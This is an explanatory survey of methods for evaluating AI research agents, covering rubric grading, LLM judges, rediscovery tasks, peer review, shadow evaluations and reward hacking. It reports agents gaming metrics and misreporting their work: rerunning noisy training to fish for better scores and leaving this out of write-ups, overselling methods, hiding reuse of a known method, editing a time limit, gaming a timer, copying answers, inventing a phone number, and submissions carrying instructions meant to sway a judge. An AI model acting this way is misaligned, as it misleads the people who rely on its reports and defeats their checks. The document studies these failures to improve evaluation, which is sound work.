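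ResearchRubrics gives some criteria negative points. For a question about the effects of social media, an answer earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing regulation, and loses 4 for uncited sweeping claims about mental health. Graders can mark each criterion as met or not met, or they can also allow "partially met". In Sharma and colleagues' illustration, the same answer gets 5 points without the "partially met" option and 3 with it, because half of the penalty then counts. Many of the questions concern business, history or consumer choices, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can do experimental science.

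### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics take a lot of work to write. PaperBenchX took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about ten hours per task. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) give this kind of effort as a reason to test rubrics written by language models for replication tasks.

An agent could also use a rubric to guide its own work. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (August 2026) notes that open-ended tasks often don't specify which analyses they require, so agents leave important ones out. Its system, AutoSciRub, writes a rubric before the research begins, then uses the criteria to guide the experiments and to check and revise the output. The paper reports that this improves the agents' work on *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a set of 40 tasks from ten fields with rubrics by human experts. The final score needs a separate rubric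 because an agent that graded itself only on its own criteria could do well by choosing easy ones.

Model-written criteria vary in quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, finds that criteria written by one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those written by other models. It also finds that a sufficiently poor rubric is worse than having none.

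Developers have also used automatically written rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. Running every experiment that a model proposes would take too long, so *Training AI Co-Scientists using Rubric Rewards*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rewards the research plan instead. A program extracts a research goal and a matching rubric from a published paper. The model writes a plan for reaching the goal, and a frozen copy of the original model grades the plan against the rubric to produce the reward.

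The grader starts out no better at research than the model it grades, but it has the rubric. To measure the gain from training, experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for machine-learning goals. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and to that of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6%. They also approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. For medical and other recent papers, a panel of language models graded the plans instead, and its grades showed a relative improvement of 12–22%.

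*PaperGym*, also from August 2026, uses each rubric in two stages. In the first, a copy of the model that can see the rubric teaches a copy that cannot. In the second, the rubric supplies the reward. This raised three small models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.8 to 5.6 points, with the smallest model gaining the most. Reversing the stages or using only one gave worse results. Both projects measure the quality of plans as written, so a plan that scores well can still fail in the laboratory.

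### Checking the judge

Grading one PaperBench submission can take an expert tens of hours, so most rubric benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Before trusting the judge, developers have to calibrate it by comparing its grades with experts' grades for the same work.

For PaperBench, people graded replications of five papers leaf by leaf, and Starace and colleagues then ran several judges on the same leaves. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, passing a leaf that the experts failed or failing one that they passed. Precision (P) is the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed. Recall (R) is the share of the experts' passes that the judge found. A common summary combines the two:

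F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge that agreed with the experts on every leaf would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The model o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830, so the team chose o3-mini. Judges built on newer models do better, but their grades for long agent outputs are still noisy.

A judge like this can rank systems correctly while making many mistakes. Suppose it wrongly grades 17% of the leaves that should pass and 17% of those that should fail. If the leaves are equally weighted, an agent that satisfies 20% of them will score about 0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17, or 30%, and one that satisfies 60% will score about 57%. The better agent still ranks first, but the weaker agent's score is 1.5 times what it should be. Averaging over more leaves makes the ranking more stable, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

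Zhang and colleagues' survey of tests for research agents cites a 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues, in which judges grading long scientific answers agreed with experts about which systems were better but agreed less about individual answers. Ranking may be enough for choosing between two agents, but not for a scientist deciding whether to trust one report or for a training procedure that rewards each attempt separately. Liu and colleagues therefore compare LifeSciBench's grader with experts on both scores and pass-or-fail decisions, and look at where the grader and the experts disagree.

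Calibration also applies only to the qualities that the experts judged. SurGE, a test of automatically written literature surveys, compared its grades for structure and content with expert rankings. Zhang and colleagues point out that this comparison did not test SurGE's separate citation grades, which the judge bases on titles and abstracts.

To test its judge, PaperBenchX adds submissions with known faults, such as incomplete simulation logs or results copied from one case to another. The judge should reject the faulty evidence and deduct points only from the criteria that depend on it. Some submissions also contain instructions to change the verdict, which the judge should ignore. These checks can catch specific weaknesses but not every bias. GPT-5.6 Sol judged all ten agents in the main results, including itself. Using one judge applies the same standard to every agent, but any bias toward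 work like its own would affect the comparison.

### Two thirds of the criteria on real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how models did on tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI regularly do, including planning research projects and designing graphics. The rubrics contained the standards that Epoch applies to its own staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an AI system.

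Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Yet Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models tended to do better on the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An average score does not represent a mistake like this well, because good code and clear writing still earn points even though the conclusion is wrong and a reader would be better off without it. One remedy is to set a high pass mark, as PaperBenchX does. Another is to separate mandatory criteria from optional ones, as Sharma and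 colleagues do, so that strengths elsewhere cannot make up for a fatal error.

The 65% figure also leaves out work that AI already does. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no task met the standard therefore depends partly on which tasks remained. It is still good evidence that a model can meet most of a task's criteria and leave a person with a lot to fix.

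Other tests give no partial credit. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work on a whole freelance project with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. These projects include architecture and video as well as data analysis, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch's. But the increase shows that all-or-nothing scores can reflect rapid progress once agents can succeed at some whole tasks.

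### The original authors' route

Rubrics based on a published study tend to describe what its authors did. An agent that used a different method, perhaps a better one, could lose points for every step it replaced. Koch acknowledges this problem in BixBench3, where a valid alternative analysis could produce files that differ from the published ones and get a low score. The tasks therefore specify which methods to use, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could have planned the work. The same is true of SciCode, which provides the steps. BixBench3 also inherits any errors in the published files.

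Rubrics for reasoning problems can be just as restrictive. In the research part of *FrontierScience* (2026), each problem has a ten-point rubric, and a score of at least seven counts as success. Some points are for intermediate steps, such as writing down a particular equation, that a solver taking another route might not need.

There is some evidence that work outside the reference can be just as good. Zhang and colleagues describe ArxivDIGESTables, a test in which systems build tables comparing scientific papers. Some columns the systems produced were missing from the human tables but were not significantly less useful. A rubric that rewarded only the human columns would have given those columns no credit.

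Defenders of replication benchmarks can answer that the method is part of the task. If a paper claims that a certain training method works, an agent that uses another method has not tested the claim. PaperBench rubrics also don't simply describe the original code. Starace and colleagues found that this code was often incomplete or contained bugs, and they did not expect it to get full marks. This is a good defence of PaperBench as a test of replication, but not of a benchmark meant to measure research in general.

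Rubric writers can also allow other methods. For each task in PaperBenchX, an expert lists the acceptable alternatives in advance, and two other experts check whether the task and its scoring are fair. The grader accepts different file layouts and units as long as the agent documents them. An agent could still lose points for using a valid method that none of the three experts thought of.

A third option is to grade the answer and ignore the method. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a set of genetics problems with simulated data. The developers control how the data are generated, so they know the right answer and a program can check it. OpenAI says this avoids a problem with rubrics, whose scores tend to vary with the choice of model and the length of the answer. But problems with a known answer can still restrict the method. Liu and colleagues write that the original GeneBench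 was designed so that only one path leads to the correct result.

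## How is research graded when the agent must find the answer itself?

A rubric based on a published study tends to reward the method that the study's authors used. To test whether an agent can find its own method, evaluators have to give it a question without prescribing how to answer it. In a rediscovery task, the agent looks for a known result that the evaluators withhold. In blind peer review, developers submit an agent's paper to a conference, and reviewers judge it without knowing who or what wrote it. Kirgis and colleagues have added the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the outcome.

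### Withholding the claims of a published paper

AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks from August 2026, turns published papers into rediscovery tasks. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, divide each paper into seven fields: premise, tension, motivation, method, experiment, key claims and conclusion. The agent sees only the premise, which summarises earlier work, and the tension, which is something that this work leaves unexplained. For example, the premise might be that larger models usually forecast better, and the tension that smaller ones do better on certain data. The agent would then have to find out why, by any method.

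The team withholds the key claims and the conclusion, and builds the task from the remaining fields. For example, the method and experiment show whether an agent could run the study. The team started with 5,878 papers and dropped those that consisted only of laboratory work, relied on private data or needed just a single lookup. The final 100 tasks cover seven scientific domains. Thirty have a numerical target, such as the best human result. The other 70 end in a qualitative finding, and nothing in the agent's environment indicates whether it is getting closer to that finding.

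On these 70 open-ended tasks, Fei and colleagues grade the agent on whether its process was rigorous and consistent with its own evidence, not on whether it reached the published conclusion. An agent that reaches a different conclusion by a sound method therefore isn't penalized, but the results don't show how often agents made the original discovery.

To build the grading scheme, experts read complete runs, noted every failure they saw and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge then applied the scheme to all the runs. It could open the agent's code, logs and data files as well as its report, and it had to support each criticism with evidence such as a log line or a file name. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 92.1% of the labels. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most patterns are absent from most runs. A statistic called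 Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of about 68%, kappa is (0.921 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75, the value Fei and colleagues report. A language model that read only the transcript, in a single call, reached a kappa of 0.53. It found 63.5% of the failures the experts marked, while the judge with access to the files found 80.7%.

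Eight pairings of a language model with agent software each attempted every task once, which gave 800 runs. Engineering problems such as crashes made up only 7.9% of the failures. In the most frequent pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work but still reported the same conclusion.

A related failure is to diagnose a problem correctly but work on something else. One agent had to estimate physical parameters in six problems, and its overall score was the average improvement over a reference method. It scored −12.1 on one problem and correctly noted in its log that this was the main thing holding the average down. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent moved on to a problem where it was already ahead and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by only 0.07, whereas halving the deficit on the worst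 problem would have raised it by 1.0.

The 82.5% figure calls for some caution. It is harder to judge how an agent thinks than to judge whether a file contradicts a report, and Fei and colleagues treat the whole group of patterns that includes this one as lower-confidence. All 800 runs are by AI agents, so the counts don't show how often human researchers ignore flaws they have noticed. The papers behind the open-ended tasks date from 2024 or later, but the agents used models from 2026, whose training data could include many of those papers.

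### Matching a recent human invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval deals with this last problem by using a result that the models could not have seen. In the first round, which Owen describes, the hidden result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from early 2026 in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing baseline, and had to develop a new post-training technique that beat the baseline without internet access.

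In InnovationEval, the agents had to produce the ideas, write the code, analyse the experiments and decide when to stop. They were free to choose their method, since any technique that produced an equal gain would have matched SDPO. But Epoch AI had already chosen the metrics that defined success.

The score is the share of SDPO's gain over the baseline that the agent's method achieved. On a generous reading, Sol scored 35%. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the parts of Sol's method that fell within the task, the score fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

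Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary randomly between runs, so even a useless method will eventually produce a good score. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol left them out of its own. Owen does not decide whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but Epoch AI excluded the gains either way.

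The write-ups also oversold the methods. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had built on that work. Most individual statements were not false, but a reader would have got the wrong impression, and Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble making a known idea work as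 well as coming up with one.

This is strong evidence about two models and one invention, but it is less clear how the agents compare with human researchers. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and human teams that spent 3,000 GPU-hours and found nothing are unlikely to have written a paper. An agent's failure to match SDPO's gain therefore doesn't show that it did worse than a typical research team would have. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

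### Blind peer review

Scientists already use peer review to judge work whose answer nobody knows in advance, and some developers have submitted their agents' papers to it. In 2025, the team behind AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The system had generated the ideas, run the experiments and written the papers. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, Intology reported that the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main conference proceedings. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

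Unlike a rediscovery task, peer review lets the agent choose its question as well as its method. Reviewers hold its paper to the same standard as human submissions, but that standard may not be very high. The workshop that considered AI Scientist-v2's three papers accepted 70% of its submissions, so three typical papers would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance if the decisions were independent.

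Reviewers also disagree a great deal. In 2014 and 2021, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) had two committees review the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100, but only 12 of them are the same, they disagree about 24 papers, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepted.

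Some of this disagreement comes from how conferences assign reviewers. Submissions have grown so fast that organisers match papers to reviewers automatically, and many papers go to people who don't know the subject well. Even a well-matched reviewer has only a few hours. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not verify every line, so a paper can pass review with errors that would show up in its code.

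A single acceptance is even weaker evidence when nobody knows how many papers the developer submitted. Agents can produce papers cheaply, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the one that was accepted. The AI Scientist-v2 team disclosed all three of its submissions, so readers can judge the success rate. Without the number of submissions, an acceptance shows only that the system produced at least one paper that satisfied one group of reviewers.

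### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted open questions like those in peer review, but with graders who knew the subject in depth. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. Each group wrote its research question without hinting at a promising approach, helped set the agent's budget, and graded the agent's paper as if reviewing for a leading conference.

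The first question was about the personality of language models. Researchers can make a model more cheerful or more formal by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to find out whether such traits can be measured and combined like positions in a space. The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the old. The agent had to use the model's internals to design an alarm that detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones.

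For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits and full web access. It could hand work to subagents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts. The authors rejected both resulting papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
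| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most strongly to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The agent's alternative alarm beat two existing methods on artificial data, but its accuracy dropped from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes in data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. David Africa found the experiments in the personality paper "bizarre, and hard to understand", with traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand.

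The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU environments and provided code to reproduce their results. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors that it could not fix. The graders also thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues trace what went wrong after that to five failures:

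1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. When reviews attacked the design of an experiment, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better one.
3. They did not backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days defending a negative conclusion.
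4. They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
5. They stopped following instructions. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

The second failure is surprising because the AI reviews were fairly good. They identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own review procedure never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also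 concludes that this reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. It finds three more kinds of failure by giving reviewers access to the code and data behind AI-written papers.

Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in AI reviews as a training signal because the AI reviewers correctly rejected both drafts. But there were only two papers, both bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

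### A repeat with a second model

The agents ran on OpenClaw, general-purpose agent software that was not made for Opus 4.8 and crashed repeatedly because of a bug. A better setup might have produced better research. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, with the same time and model budgets.

Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate or write the paper. It found and used a dataset with real changes, which Opus 4.8 had mostly failed to do. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

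Sol behaved more honestly in the shadow evaluation than in InnovationEval. In the shadow evaluation, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, and the Opus agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In InnovationEval, Sol reran training until the numbers improved and left this out of its write-up. The difference may be because InnovationEval gave the agents a number to raise and the shadow evaluation did not, but the tasks and instructions also differed in many other ways.

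### Can two papers support the conclusion?

Two papers from one field are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each already had their own answer to the same question. In a side comment that he would have left out of a formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper". That may be a fair criticism, but it uses the original solution as the standard. An agent with a better idea that the original authors had missed could have received the same comment.

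Kirgis and colleagues accept that blind grading would have been preferable, but argue that the faults were too plain for bias to explain the rejections. They add that the AI reviewers, which had no solution of their own to defend, raised many of the same objections. They have also released the reviews, and the complete materials for the question whose original paper is now public, so that other experts can judge. These responses answer the worry about bias fairly well for these two papers, but graders' preferences could easily decide the outcome if an agent produces a borderline paper in a future shadow evaluation.

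The graders' experience can also help an agent. Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent had tried do not work in his own experience, so he could confirm part of its negative result. A blind reviewer without that experience could not have told a true negative result from a badly run experiment.

Another objection is that the human authors had months and far more GPU time than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues reply that those authors considered the budget sufficient for a substantive answer to one question from their paper, that the Opus agents left much of it unspent, and that the graders criticised the choice of experiments rather than their number. The last point is the most persuasive, because an agent that gives up its best idea after a quick test will not necessarily use an extra month well. But the experiment required the agent to write a paper, even if it had found nothing worth publishing,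 which may have encouraged it to inflate a negative result.

The team's expectations could also have influenced the study. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. Before seeing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so even people close to the project did not consider the outcome certain.

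Newer models may already be better at some of this work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model designs experiments on eight fixed research problems while a separate agent writes the code. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about one thirtieth as much as the best human attempts and was 2.3 times as efficient, though the 95% confidence interval for efficiency runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This suggests that poor experimental design is not a lasting limit on AI agents. But models in TasteVal can tell from a score whether their last experiment helped, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as progress.

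That difference affects forecasts of AI progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains why using Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process becomes faster. If AI makes a share p of research s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster. For example, if half of the work becomes a hundred times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or just under two. It is still unclear how large the slow part is, and some important AI research may consist mainly of improving known metrics.

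### Open-world evaluations

Shadow evaluations belong to a broader group of tests that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call open-world evaluations. In a typical one, an agent works on a single long task in a real setting, people help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read its logs instead of relying on one score. A test can qualify without having all of these features.

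In the project's first experiment, an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Development took $25, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app. The team also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only that the app was published.

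Evaluators cannot examine each run this closely in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, but such a benchmark can rank models and estimate how often they succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations do neither well, because two runs of one agent can differ more than two different agents do. A single success is useful as an early warning because it shows that something is possible, but a failure is harder to interpret, since a better prompt or newer software might have prevented it. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore adds a good deal to the first two shadow evaluations.

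### Choosing between the designs

| | Rediscovery task | Blind peer review | Shadow evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | High once the result enters training data | No fixed answer to memorise, but the agent can reuse known ideas | Low until the original paper becomes public |
| Cost | Thousands of dollars of computing per agent in InnovationEval, plus checking | Low for the developer, with hours of unpaid work for reviewers | $3,000 of model credits plus GPU time per run, and days of expert work |
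| Main source of bias | The choice of a successful human result for comparison | Chance, reviewers' limited expertise and unreported rejections | Graders who know that AI did the work and have their own solution |
| Openness to an unexpected method | High if only the final gain counts | High if the reviewers understand the method | High if the graders can set aside their own method |

Correcting one weakness often makes another worse. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar project in the natural sciences, by Ahmed and others, whose graders did not write the original studies. Those graders have no solution of their own to defend, but the studies are already public, so an agent may know the answer. Sherburn keeps the TasteVal tasks secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. Shadow evaluations need a steady supply of unpublished papers and willing authors,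 because each question loses much of its value once the paper comes out.

A rediscovery task with a measured gain is the most practical choice for a developer who wants to compare many models, provided that the result is recent and someone inspects the runs. A shadow evaluation is better for finding out why an agent fails. Neither tests whether the agent can choose a worthwhile question, because people supply the question in both. Under peer review, the agent can choose its own question, but an acceptance doesn't show whether the question or the execution impressed the reviewers. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) test choosing questions and designing studies separately in political economy. They report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

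## How do agents score well without doing the research?

Unlike the shadow evaluations, most tasks for research agents give the agent a metric to improve, and an agent can sometimes improve it without doing the research that the metric is meant to measure. In 2024, Sakana's AI Scientist ran into a time limit on its experiments and edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) found that language models hacked the reward in 30.5% of open-ended research-pipeline runs and 2.9% of narrow ones, without being prompted to cheat.

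Reward hacks differ in which part of the task specification fails, and so do the defences against them.

| What fails | What the agent does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the test | Finds the answers and copies them | Block access and inspect the logs |
| Protection of the scorer | Changes the scoring program or the results it reads | Run the scorer where the agent cannot reach it |
| Definition of the metric | Raises the number without improving what it stands for | Close the loophole and measure again |
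| Choice of data | Relies on a pattern that will not hold elsewhere | Score the solution on fresh data |
| Rule for picking a result | Repeats noisy runs and reports the best | Rerun the winner |

### Answers within reach

A hidden test stops being useful once agents can find it. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a collection of tasks built from scientific software, nineteen set-up scripts had switched the network setting back to public, although the team believed it had cut the agents off from the internet. When the team later read through 5,314 attempts, it found 455 commands directed at the original software projects and confirmed 21 successful downloads. The scorer had marked 13 of those attempts as solved. These were a tiny share of the total, but the task files would not have revealed them because they still described the network as closed. The team now allows connections only to an approved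 list and voids any attempt with a confirmed download.

Copied answers can also account for a large part of a reported score. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' stored histories. If it could have solved none of those problems honestly, its score would have been about 61%.

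Developers can search for leaks before they run a test, but a sensitive search takes a lot of human work. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a program scanned everything the agents could see in seven tasks and raised 348 alarms. A person read each one in context, and none was a real leak. Some alarms came from the phrase "ground truth", which the agents had used for test cases they invented.

Another option is to have a second agent audit the records afterwards. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes auditor agents that detected prohibited internet downloads. To test the auditors, the team took 50 claims from each of three research agents and inflated half of them. The auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's records, which include checkpoints and the origin of each result, than with the other two agents' records. How well an audit works therefore depends partly on what the research agent has to record.

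### A scorer the agent can alter

Most benchmarks forbid agents to edit the scoring program, but an agent may still be able to influence it. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that audits benchmarks for such weaknesses. It first maps how a benchmark handles an agent's work and then looks for eight types of flaw. Some give the agent too much access, such as an environment shared with the scorer, and others are gaps in the scoring logic. Finally, BenchJack tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything, using only the information and actions available to an agent in a normal run.

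BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached a near-perfect score on nine of them without solving a single task. One of the nine was MLE-bench, where the main problems were that the agent could access the answers and the scoring logic had gaps. Most of the others test programming or computer use rather than research, but research benchmarks use much of the same infrastructure.

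These results mean that a high score alone doesn't prove that an agent did the work. BenchJack's search for weaknesses was deliberate, though, so the published scores on the ten benchmarks aren't necessarily false.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The team attributes the difference between repairs to the benchmarks' original designs. If the agent and the scorer run in the same process, a patch can block one way for the agent to reach the scorer but can't separate the two.

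Four benchmarks with better designs went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and BenchJack found no remaining hackable tasks in two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, so they may have missed the same flaws.

Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach from the start is safer. The agent submits its files, and a machine it has never had access to runs them and computes the score. PaperBench does part of this by rerunning each submission on a clean machine.

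### A metric with a loophole

A well-protected scorer can still measure the wrong thing. In July 2026, evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as quickly as possible on one A100 GPU. Each model had five runs, with 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run and no internet access.

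Fable started from the existing record of 1.98 seconds and found a real improvement. Its program trained first on images shrunk from 32 to 24 pixels across, then on 28-pixel images and finally on full-sized ones. The smaller images carry less information, but they make the early steps much faster. This technique is common in other speed contests, but nobody had published it for this one. Fable's best program used it and took 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%.

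The timer used during the runs showed a 22.0% improvement, but this came partly from several changes that did not make training more efficient. Fable moved some of the data preparation to before the clock started, although the record time included that work. It also resubmitted programs, hoping to get a faster machine, and added an untimed 60-second pause to let the chip cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. With the preparation left untimed, its best program would have scored 1.766 seconds, and selecting fast machines could have lowered this to 1.726.

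The evaluators responded by counting set-up time for every program, fixing the type of machine, and averaging over many machines. They also measured the final solutions 200 times each, compared with 4 to 16 times during the runs.

The instructions may have made the gaming worse. In many cases, Fable finished what it considered the legitimate work and then received an automatic message telling it to keep improving its solution until the budget ran out. It added the cooling pause after one such message, when it still had half its tokens left. Letting agents choose when to stop also has a drawback, since agents in the shadow evaluations stopped too early. But an agent that must use its whole budget is likely to look for less legitimate gains once it runs out of good ideas.

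Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record, so the evaluators gave them an older program to start from. The timed gains were 22.9% and 23.4%. Both models had also tried to game the timer, but most of these gains came from shortening the training schedule. The evaluators had lengthened that schedule so that the starting program would reach 94% every time. Shortening it was fair, but the resulting gains are weak evidence of the models' research ability.

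### Shortcuts in the data

Sometimes the scorer works as intended and the problem is in the data. If the test set shares an accidental pattern with the training data, an agent can use the pattern to score well, but its solution will fail on data without that pattern. This is a form of leakage, in which information that would be unavailable in real use gets into a model's training or testing.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted such shortcuts deliberately. Each of their three tasks gives the agent training data, a public test set and a read-only scorer, and asks for the best public score. The agent never sees a second test set, which lacks the shortcut. In one task, the samples come from different sources, such as users or devices, and each has a target value:

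target = learnable signal + source offset + noise

The agent can estimate the signal from 50 measurements. The offset is a random number for each device and can't be inferred from the measurements, but the agent can work it out by averaging the device's training targets. Suppose a device has a signal of 2 and an offset of 3. A model that estimates only the signal predicts 2 and misses by 3, apart from the noise, while a model that has memorized the device's offset predicts 5. The hidden test contains only new devices, so the memorized offsets don't help there.

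In another task, the public test samples have near-copies in the training data with the same target values. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so a method can beat 50% only by luck or by fitting the public labels.

Seven agents each made 180 runs, and two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% when sources overlapped, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Developers have since replaced most of these models with newer ones.

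On the first two tasks, the typical error of hacked solutions rose by a median of 1.005 between the public and hidden tests, compared with 0.012 for the other solutions. On the coin-flip task, hacked solutions lost a median of 25 percentage points of accuracy, compared with half a point for the others. These gaps show that little of the hacked solutions' apparent success was real, but they don't independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because the judges had seen the hidden scores.

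The low reward-hacking rate for coin flips leaves out much of the rule-breaking. Agents often read the test labels, which the instructions prohibited, and used them to compare candidate models. The judges did not count this as reward hacking if the final solution didn't depend on it.

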